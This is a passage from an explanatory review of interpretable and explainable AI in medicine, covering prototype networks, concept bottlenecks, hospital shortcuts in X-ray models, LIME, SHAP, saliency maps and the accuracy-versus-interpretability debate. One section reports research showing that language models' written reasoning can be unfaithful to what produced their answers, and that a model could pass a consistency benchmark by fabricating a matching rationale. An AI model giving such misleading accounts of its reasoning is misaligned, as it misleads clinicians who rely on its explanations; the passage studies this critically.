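Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted the design to breast masses on mammograms. They first tried a plain ProtoPNet. Its accuracy looked good, but only about half of the area that it matched most strongly lay inside the mass. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the mass's edge on 30 images, and the researchers penalized the network for matches elsewhere. The share inside the mass rose to 94%, but the share on the relevant part of the edge was still only 41%.

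The finished network compares a mass with 11 prototypes and gives it three scores: $c$ for a circumscribed (sharply defined) edge, $i$ for an indistinct one and $s$ for a spiculated (spiky) one. It then calculates the risk of cancer from these scores alone:

$$P(\text{cancer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},\qquad t=\frac{-16c-10i+6s-155}{100}$$

Each extra point for spiculation raises the odds of cancer by about 6%, and each extra point for a circumscribed edge cuts them by about 15%. The breast score cards described earlier also used the edge of the mass, but a person had to record it. Here the network judges the edge, and a radiologist can look at the matching patches and disagree.

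In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a similar network for EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. It sorts 50-second recordings from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Each of its 45 prototypes is a whole recording, and 15 of them represent cases between two classes. This task is noisier than naming objects in photographs, because the experts who labelled the recordings agreed with each other only 52% of the time on average.

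| Task | Prototype network, AUC | Black box, AUC | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edge of a breast mass | 0.951 | 0.947 | 78 images |
| Whether the mass is cancer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 75 images |
| EEG pattern | 0.91 | 0.89 | 35,740 recordings, 761 patients |

These results suggest that models can use prototypes without losing much accuracy, but every comparison has flaws. In the invented clinic used earlier, the gap of 0.03 on cancer would mean about 65 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients. With only 75 images, the gap could also be due to chance. The researchers had stopped training the black box at the point where it did best on the test images, which inflated its score.

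Some of the black box's advantage in predicting cancer might also be of little use to a doctor. The researchers point out that it could infer a woman's age from the density of her healthy breast tissue. Age predicts cancer, but the radiologist already knows the woman's age and might count it twice. The radiologists' estimates had an AUC of 0.91, higher than either network's.

Doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer. Barnett and colleagues therefore argue that a prediction without an explanation would not change the patient's care, since doctors would recommend a biopsy whether it was 5% or 95%. They conclude that the network is useful only if it explains its predictions. Those predictions would also have to be reliable around 2%, which AUC doesn't measure.

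The setup of the EEG comparison favoured the prototype network. Its designers started from the black box's trained layers and gave it 50 seconds of recording, while the black box was built to take 10 seconds. Its lead is also less certain than the number of recordings suggests, because many came from the same patients. When the researchers resampled whole patients, the prototype network had the higher overall AUC in only 77% of the resamples. Its AUC fell to 0.85 at a second hospital, and the researchers give no AUC for the black box there.

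Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on prototype models and concluded that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining a black-box model afterwards. The review recommends five research directions, including improving the prototype models' predictive performance.

### Likenesses that people cannot see

The EEG researchers describe their network's explanations as having "perfect fidelity". This is true of the last steps, in which the network weights the similarities and adds them up. But each similarity comes from comparing two lists of 1,275 numbers, and the layers that produce those lists are as hard to follow as any black box. The researchers acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer how much features such as wave height counted. One person who tried the system said it "seemed to struggle the most with coming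 up with comparable eeg."

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed how far the network's similarity scores can depart from a person's judgment of similarity. They took bird photographs that a ProtoPNet classified correctly and altered some pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The network still predicted the right species, but it now matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score.

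Nobody is likely to tamper with a hospital's scans in this way, so their other experiment is more worrying for medicine. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which left faint traces that the network learned to use. When the researchers gave it an uncompressed version of a test photograph, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two versions looked alike. The explanation had shown a part of a bird, with no sign that the compression mattered. Training on altered images made the network more robust but less accurate.

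A prototype also doesn't show whether a match depends on colour, shape or texture. Elhadri and colleagues describe a method that shows several examples of each prototype, but users still have to guess what the examples have in common. They add that prototype models have trouble picking out the relevant region in medical images. Most people would notice a head matched to a stomach, but a wrong match between two grey patches of lung is much harder to spot.

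### Predicting the findings first

A concept bottleneck model bases its diagnosis on findings that doctors already use, rather than on unnamed similarities. One network predicts the findings from the image, and a second, smaller model predicts the diagnosis from the findings alone. Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays. Their model estimated ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then used them to grade arthritis severity from 0 to 3.

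Developers can train the two parts separately or together. Training them together means minimizing

$$\text{error in the grade}+\lambda\times\text{error in the findings}$$

so a small $\lambda$ lets the model distort the findings if that improves the grade.

The best versions had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network that doesn't predict the findings first. They matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. The design suits knee grading unusually well, though, because radiologists assign the grade from those same findings. On bird photographs, the best concept model misidentified 19.9% of birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. A model limited to a list of findings will probably lose accuracy if the disease also has signs that aren't on the list.

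The main attraction is that a doctor can correct the model. If it reports a bone spur that the radiologist recognizes as a flaw in the image, she can set that finding to zero, and the second part recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted findings with the recorded ones, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They simulated these corrections from the data set's labels, so the result shows the effect of accurate corrections, and a busy radiologist might do worse.

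The second part of the knee model was still a small neural network. A doctor could change a finding and see the grade change, but could not read a formula connecting the two. When the researchers replaced this network with a simple weighted sum, the model was about as accurate before any corrections, but corrections improved it less, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

The published results on skin images are more about recognizing findings than about diagnosis. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 for two concept models on features that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-whitish veil. These figures don't show how accurate a diagnosis based on those features would be, or whether a black box would do better.

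Labelling findings takes experts' time, so some methods find and name the concepts automatically, but the names can be useless. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the concepts that several such models used to classify a skin lesion. One model's top concept for predicting melanoma was "magnesium". Another's was "cancer", which only restates the prediction.

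### Findings that carry hidden information

Even when the concepts in a concept model have sensible names, their scores can also carry information that the names don't describe. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a knee model gives bone spurs a score of 0.81 when the rest of the X-ray suggests severe arthritis and 0.79 when it doesn't. A doctor would read both scores as "probably a spur", but the second part of the model can learn to treat them differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that someone is male.

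Leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't make the predictions worse, but it can cause corrections to increase the error. When Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with $\lambda$ at 0.01, replacing its findings with the true ones did so slightly. The second part apparently relied on something in the scores other than the findings.

One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each finding, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a "hard" bottleneck. This removes the difference between 0.81 and 0.79, along with any real difference between a large spur and a small one. Other designs instead add a side channel, a direct route from the image to the diagnosis. That can recover accuracy when the list of findings is incomplete, but correcting a finding may then have little effect, because the same information can still reach the diagnosis through the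 side channel.

A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### X-ray networks that could recognize the hospital

A study by Zech and colleagues shows a problem these designs would have to catch. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

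A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined AUC was much higher because the network could raise it by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk score. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

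A network could also identify, without error, whether an image came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). A hospital that trains and tests a network only on its own patients can therefore have the same problem.

The strongest evidence that the pneumonia networks used such clues comes from an experiment in which the researchers chose how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training data:

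| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an X-ray came from didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well in both tests. The more the hospital helped, the higher the network scored on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did worse in Indiana whenever the hospital helped at all. Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays, so its individual figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

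A prototype network that relied on the metal token would probably have revealed this, because one of its prototypes would have shown the token. A radiologist could then have deleted that prototype. Similarly, Zech and colleagues warn that a network meant to detect a collapsed lung may instead detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and so miss patients who haven't been treated yet. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, and a prototype showing a drain would make it obvious.

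The same network's prototypes could easily have failed to reveal the subtler clues. If the network recognized a hospital by how the hospital's software processes images, the prototype would look like an ordinary patch of lung, just as the prototypes in the JPEG experiment looked like ordinary parts of birds.

A concept bottleneck would stop the token from affecting the diagnosis directly, but the network that predicts the findings could still use it. Consolidation, a cloudy area of lung that often accompanies pneumonia, was recorded in 59.7% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 4.2% of the NIH's. Recognizing the hospital would therefore also help a network predict consolidation, and a doctor would see only a plausible medical finding.

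Koh and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by giving each bird species its own type of background in training, then shuffling the backgrounds in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the best concept models misidentified 48.2%. The concepts helped because many species share a feature such as a black wing, so the concept models learned to recognize it against many backgrounds. Two hospitals provide much less variety to learn from.

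Zech and colleagues found the problem without a readable network. They tested their network at each hospital separately, then at a third, and used heat maps to locate the tokens. Testing at other hospitals is a more dependable safeguard against such shortcuts than a readable design, though it can't show which clue the network relied on.

### Language models that write out their reasons

A large language model can read a patient's notes, propose a diagnosis and write a paragraph defending it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes language models' results on standardized medical exams and sets of clinical questions as strong. Exams are easier than practice because someone has already chosen and written down the relevant facts of the case.

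High exam scores also don't show that a model reasons well. The same paper describes a hypothetical medical student who has memorized that "elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium". The student would get many exam questions right but could still miss a patient whose confusion comes from a stroke.

The paper tests whether models' stated reasons are stable, survive harmless rewording of the question, and are causally faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the answer. Correct answers often had less faithful reasons than wrong ones. A doctor therefore can't assume that a model with a good diagnostic record also accurately explains how it reached its diagnoses.

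Some of the apparent unfaithfulness of correct answers could come from how researchers test causal faithfulness. They commonly change a fact that the explanation relies on and check whether the answer changes. But if a patient has five clear signs of delirium, removing one shouldn't change anyone's diagnosis, even that of a doctor who had sincerely cited it. Models tend to get easy cases right, and easy cases tend to have several such signs.

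In another kind of test, the question includes a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer and its stated reasons never mention the hint, they omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) states one position in its title, but it also cites a paper arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and another showing that measured faithfulness depends on the method used to judge it.

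A chain of thought has one advantage over an explanation written afterwards, because it comes before the model's answer and can influence it, much as the findings do in a concept bottleneck. But the model still has access to the whole question, so it can also reach the answer without using the chain of thought.

Checking that the reasons and the diagnosis agree doesn't close that channel. *DermoGPT* (2026) presents a language model for skin images and a benchmark that its developers call a "soft" concept bottleneck. The benchmark tests whether the model describes a lesion correctly, whether its reasoning builds on that description, and whether its diagnosis is consistent with both. A model could pass by reaching the diagnosis first and then describing a lesion to match.

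A fluent rationale therefore doesn't make a language model interpretable. Nobody can follow how the model turns the patient's notes into a diagnosis, and someone still has to test whether the rationale accurately describes that process. The rationale can still be useful. If the model cites a high potassium level, the doctor can look it up, and a good argument for a diagnosis is worth considering whatever its source.

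The rationale is least reliable for context-sensitive decisions, such as the earlier case of the patient who started a new medicine yesterday. The stated reasons may include the medicine even though it did not affect the estimated risk of bleeding, or omit it even though it did. The doctor could learn more by deleting the medicine from the notes and asking again to see whether the estimate changes.

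## Keeping the higher-scoring model and explaining it afterwards

If post-hoc explanations worked well enough, a hospital could keep its most accurate model and still tell a doctor why a patient's risk is high. But the common methods explain different things, and a doctor who confuses them can draw the wrong conclusion even when the explanation is correct.

### Fitting a simple model around one patient

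Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example with a different age or blood pressure, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a simple model $g$ to the results, usually a weighted sum with few terms, by minimizing

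$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for copy $z$, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real patient $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the complexity of $g$. The explanation consists of the weights in $g$.

Someone has to choose how quickly $\pi_x$ shrinks, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose a black box predicts a risk of 10% for everyone under 65 and 50% for everyone else, and the patient is 60. If LIME uses only copies aged 56 to 64, age appears to have no effect. If it gives equal weight to copies spread evenly from 40 to 80, the risk appears to rise steadily by 1.4 percentage points a year, with no jump at 65.

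### Dividing a prediction among the variables

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the variables. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The share of variable $j$ is

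$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ variables and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the variables in $S$ have the patient's values. In effect, the formula adds the variables one at a time, records how much each changes the average prediction, and averages the results over every possible order.

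Take an invented model that predicts the risk of bleeding from two variables, with a quarter of all patients in each cell:

| | No blood thinner | Blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 4% | 12% |
| 75 or over | 8% | 40% |

For an 80-year-old on a blood thinner, the prediction is 24 percentage points above the 16% average, and SHAP divides that difference among the model's inputs. The average prediction is 24% for patients aged 75 or over and 26% for patients on a blood thinner.

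| Order | Points for age | Points for blood thinner |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 24 − 16 = 8 | 40 − 24 = 16 |
| Blood thinner first | 40 − 26 = 14 | 26 − 16 = 10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 11 | 13 |

The model predicts a risk of 8% for an 80-year-old without the medicine. A doctor might instead take the 13 points to mean that the predicted risk would be 27%. The SHAP values are correct, but they compare this patient with the average patient and split the large joint effect of age and medicine between the two variables.

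Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only Shapley values divide a prediction among its variables in a way that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, and an absent variable must get nothing. If a variable contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other variables are present, its share in the second must be at least as large. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this leaves open how to define $v$, which affects the shares.

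According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee initially defined $v$ as the model's expected output given the variables observed so far. Suppose half the patients take a blood thinner, and those same patients are the only ones with an irregular heartbeat. A model that uses only the blood thinner predicts 30% for them and 10% for the rest. For a patient on the blood thinner, the prediction is 10 points above average, and the original definition gives 5 points each to the blood thinner and the heartbeat, although the model never uses the heartbeat. A common alternative varies each variable independently and gives all 10 points to the blood thinner. But it has to run the model on combinations that never occur in the records, where the output may be meaningless.

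The number of sets $S$ doubles with each added variable and passes a million with 20 variables, so programs often estimate the shares from a sample of these sets. KernelSHAP does this for any model, while TreeSHAP works faster by using the structure of decision trees.

### Heat maps and counterfactual explanations

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours each part of the image by how much it affected the prediction. Some methods calculate how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others cover one patch at a time and run the network again.

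Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps for one photograph look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result. Usually the program looks for the smallest such change:

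$$\min_{x'}\ \text{distance}(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<t$$

where $t$ is the threshold for a positive result. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that explanations of this kind could help doctors decide whether they agree with a model's reasoning. For the 80-year-old, one would be "without the blood thinner, the predicted risk would be 8%". Anyone can check this by running the model again, which makes it more dependable than an approximation.

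However, a prediction may have several counterfactuals, and some are useless to the patient. For example, the predicted risk would also fall, to 12%, if the patient were under 75. A counterfactual describes the model, so it may be wrong about the patient. If the pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern, "with asthma, the risk would be lower" would have described the network correctly but been dangerous as medical advice.

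### The case against relying on explanations

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. This applies most directly when the explanation is a simple model that imitates the whole black box. She adds that if the two models agree on 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them. A hospital can partly solve this by running both models on each patient and discarding the explanation when the models disagree.

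An imitation that matches the black box's predictions by using different information is harder to detect. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could use race and still match most of the predictions. Rudin argues that ProPublica should not have concluded from its simple model of COMPAS, which included race, that COMPAS itself depended on race. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

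Her argument shows that no short explanation of a complicated model can be complete, so a doctor can't treat a few SHAP values as a description of how the model works. A partial explanation can still be true, as when a counterfactual is exactly right about one patient.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanations produced afterwards may have no causal connection to the prediction. A doctor who reads them gets "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better. Small changes to an image can also produce very different explanations. And if a prediction harms a patient, an approximate explanation could mislead anyone investigating the mistake.

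They also think requiring explanations could make predictions worse, because developers might avoid accurate models that are hard to approximate. They would rather have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Many doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing how the trials worked, and rely on other experts to check them.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticises the use of explanations in decisions about individual patients. It accepts that explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour. For an individual patient, though, a user often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to rely on intuition. A saliency map that highlights the right part of the lung looks reassuring even if the network used that part for a bad reason.

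### How closely explanations match the model

Testing fidelity is difficult because nobody knows the right explanation of a black box. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, avoided this problem by applying the explanation methods to a readable model. They trained an explainable boosting machine to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. Because the model is a sum of visible terms, they could calculate exactly how important each variable was.

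With 25 samples, KernelSHAP's ranking of the variables had a Kendall's tau of 0.724 with the true ranking, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 86% of pairs of variables in the right order. Tau rose to 0.870, or about 94% of pairs, with 500 samples. LIME's tau stayed at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it used, and its top ten variables included only about six of the true top ten.

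This is good evidence against using LIME to rank variables, but weaker evidence about its explanations for individual patients. The test averaged over many people. Also, LIME's weights measure slopes near each patient, so they may rank variables differently from the model's own terms even when LIME works as intended.

SHAP values always add up to the prediction, which can make them look more trustworthy than they are. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that the sums were correct to within rounding error for all 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations. It also notes that the method guarantees correct sums, which don't show whether the explanations are stable. In the bleeding example, giving all 24 points to age would also produce the right total.

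LIME creates its altered patients at random, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that small changes in this sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its newer variant followed the black box more closely than LIME on every data set and classifier tested, and that its results varied less.

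The best explanation method can depend on the test. *SMILE* (2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a network's built-in explainer on CT scans. When the researchers kept only the regions marked as important, the predicted probability fell by an average of 36.4% for LIME, 48.1% for SHAP and 30.2% for the built-in explainer. LIME beat SHAP on this test, but its explanations changed more when the scans were slightly altered, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.48 against 0.37 for SHAP and 0.22 for the built-in explainer. The researchers designed the built-in explainer themselves, so others need to confirm its lead.

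Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. If patients' ages in the LIME example are spread evenly from 40 to 80, the average prediction is 25%. SHAP gives the 60-year-old's age −15 points because this patient's risk is 10%. LIME gives age an effect of zero or of 1.4 points a year, depending on the neighbourhood. A counterfactual explanation would be that the risk rises to 50% at 65. All three describe the model correctly, but a doctor who saw only one could easily misunderstand the model.

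Saliency maps have done poorly in several tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which some maps were insensitive to changes in the network's parameters. In another experiment, researchers deleted the pixels that the maps ranked highest and retrained the network, and several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking. Later work found that filling the deleted areas with a fixed value can distort such tests, so some maps may be better than they seemed.

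*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point on the map lay on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Across ten findings, the best mapping method hit the right area 29.4% less often than a separate group of radiologists did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the maps misrepresented the network or the network was using the wrong part of the image. A faithful map of a network that relied on a metal token in the corner would also miss the radiologists' outlines.

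A more direct test is to cover parts of the image and see whether covering the highlighted parts changes the prediction most. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combined this with two tests of location. Every medical vision-language model it examined, which handles both images and text, failed at least one of the three tests, while the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed them all. A hospital therefore can't assume that a mapping method that works on one network will work on another.

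### Finding faults before a model reaches patients

An unreliable explanation can still be useful to a developer, who can test it with an experiment. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest that sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the forest relied on a quirk of the data set and would fail on ordinary documents. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that saliency maps showed that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays used areas outside the lungs. One of these areas contained a marker showing that staff had used a portable scanner, which they tend to do for sicker patients.

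SHAP might also have exposed the asthma error in the pneumonia network. If the network had learned the pattern, SHAP's explanations for patients with asthma would probably have shown asthma lowering their predicted risk, and a doctor could have objected.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explanation methods, including those of Ghassemi and colleagues. They accept that explanations can be unfaithful and that there is no agreed way to measure their quality, but see these as problems to work on. On the worry about users' biases, they point out that many researchers misuse p-values, yet few people would abandon significance testing for that reason. They add that users need training and that different users need different explanations.

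Their reply about individual patients depends on the kind of data. With an image, a doctor can't tell whether the network recognized a kidney in the highlighted area or something else. But if an explanation lists a patient's glucose and body mass index, the doctor knows what they mean and can judge whether they are plausible reasons. This helps doctors catch explanations that look wrong, but not those that look plausible and misrepresent the model, which is the case that worries Babic and colleagues most.

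Cinà and colleagues also reject the idea that one must choose between explanations and clinical trials. Trials are slow and expensive and often fail, so it makes sense to discard clinically implausible models first. In response to the comparison with drugs, they point to X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways that people need to control. Both sides could accept explanations as a filter before a trial. Cinà and colleagues recommend using a simple, readable model whenever possible.

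### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanations

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer tried to measure how much of a black-box model its explanations convey. They reasoned that a good description of a model should let someone reproduce its predictions. For each variable, they sorted patients or other cases into 20 groups by the variable's value and averaged its SHAP values in each group to get a curve. They then predicted new cases by adding up the curves, fitting only the overall level.

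They did the same with LIME. They also tested partial dependence plots, which set one variable to each of its values in turn for every case and average the black box's predictions. The AUCs below are averages over eight public data sets with yes-or-no outcomes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
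| Built from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations performs well, because users keep its accuracy and lose little of what the GAM would have shown them. They present this as evidence against Rudin's position, though they don't think it settles the matter. In the invented clinic from earlier, the black box's lead of 0.017 over the GAM would mean about 44 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients, which could be a worthwhile gain.

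But the explanations don't account for that lead. The predictor built from SHAP scored slightly below the GAM, so the curves convey only roughly what a readable model would. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which separate curves can't show. For example, the 80-year-old on a blood thinner is at high risk because of the combination of her age and the drug, and the black box is most likely to beat a simple GAM for patients like her.

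On 13 data sets, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions, and the LIME curves reproduced 54%. Much of LIME's error came from understating the size of the effects, since rescaling each curve raised its score to 76%.

The data limit what a hospital can conclude. Only three of the eight data sets in the table are medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), and the largest of those has 768 patients. The GAM had no pairwise terms, but explainable boosting machines can include them and almost matched the best complex model in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, so a stronger readable model might have closed much of the gap here too. The researchers also removed one data set on which partial dependence plots failed badly.

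The test also averages out differences between patients, since everyone of the same age gets the same contribution from age. It therefore measures what someone would learn from SHAP plots of the whole data set, and doesn't address Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism of explanations for individual patients. No one read the explanations as part of the test, and Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could score well by spreading its information over forty variables and still be useless in practice.

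They also tested whether common measures of explanation quality can detect a bad explanation, by damaging explanations on purpose and comparing the scores before and after. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on few variables gave the damaged version a better score about two-thirds of the time. A third, called infidelity, usually gave a better score to an explanation whose values had been shuffled at random. A vendor's claim that its explanations score well therefore means little unless the measure passes a test like this.

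### Which uses need a readable model

Post-hoc methods are suitable when someone can check the result before it affects a patient. A developer who sees a suspicious saliency map can cover the highlighted part of the image and run the network again, and a researcher can treat a surprising SHAP value as a hypothesis to test. Babic and colleagues criticize post-hoc methods but accept these uses.

They also accept black boxes for some diagnoses. Their example is a neural network that detects more than 15 types of abnormal heart rhythm, where they think accuracy matters more than understanding. A hospital that uses such a network should base its trust on trials and on tests with its own patients. An explanation may help a doctor notice an occasional error, but a plausible explanation isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

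Babic and colleagues would use a readable model, even if it were less accurate, for decisions such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients and staff need to know the rules before anyone applies them, and an approximate reason given afterwards doesn't meet that need.

Some errors that can be reduced by editing an explainable model can also be reduced in a black box without editing it, which makes the ability to edit a weaker reason to choose the explainable model. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study, the explainable boosting machine detected a smaller share of heart attacks in women than in men, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting the baseline for each group reduced the gap to 1.0 point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap in XGBoost, a black box, from 12.7 points to 1.1. Editing matters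 more for an error like the one about asthma, which a different threshold wouldn't fix.

Readability also matters when the doctor knows something relevant that the model leaves out. If the 80-year-old stopped her blood thinner this morning, the doctor can change that entry and run the black box again. But if she has started falling, and the model has no entry for falls, the doctor has to adjust for that danger without counting it twice. With a short additive model, the doctor can look for terms that already reflect it, such as muscle weakness. With a black box, the doctor has to guess which inputs to change, and may miss one that matters.

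A hospital should first check that the black box performs better than the explainable model. On the heart-attack survey, after Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two variables that revealed the diagnosis, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.843 and the best of the ten models had 0.844. With a difference that small, the hospital could use the explainable model and would not need to explain a black box afterwards.

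## The ethical arguments for and against giving up accuracy

Suppose a hospital has compared its two models properly and the black box diagnoses more patients correctly. If the hospital chooses the readable model, it accepts more wrong advice in return for advice whose reasoning its doctors can follow. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and finds no consensus and no trend towards one. It names the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first.

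### London's case for accuracy

In 2019 London argued against a general requirement that medical models be explainable. His argument has four steps:

1. Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.
2. Medical explanations are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Good test results are therefore a better guide than a good explanation.
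3. A readable model doesn't supply the missing explanation, because its terms show associations in past records and not causes. Doctors who mistake one for the other may use the model for purposes that nobody has tested.
4. Less accurate tests harm patients, since they miss some people's diseases and send others for unnecessary tests.

London concludes that, without concrete assurance of other benefits to offset this harm, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

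London objects only to a blanket preference for simpler models, a narrower conclusion than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. He allows for evidence that a simpler model helps patients in other ways. He wants hospitals to use each model only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits him with insisting that these tests measure patients' health as well as the model's predictions. If a trial showed that patients did better when their doctors used the simple model, London would have no reason to object to its use.

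The claim about harm also depends on a real gap in accuracy. London's argument is weak in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, where the best readable model almost matched the best complex one. It is strong on Wu and colleagues' blood clot data, where logistic regression was much less accurate, unless a better readable model closes the gap.

Grote and Buchholz write in *Shaking up the dogma* that they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict with each other. But a hospital doesn't need a general proof, because it can measure the difference in accuracy between its own two models.

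Blackman and Veerapen think logic alone shows that requiring an interpretable model may reduce accuracy, because the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. But Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a hospital with limited records can't count on finding the best model overall.

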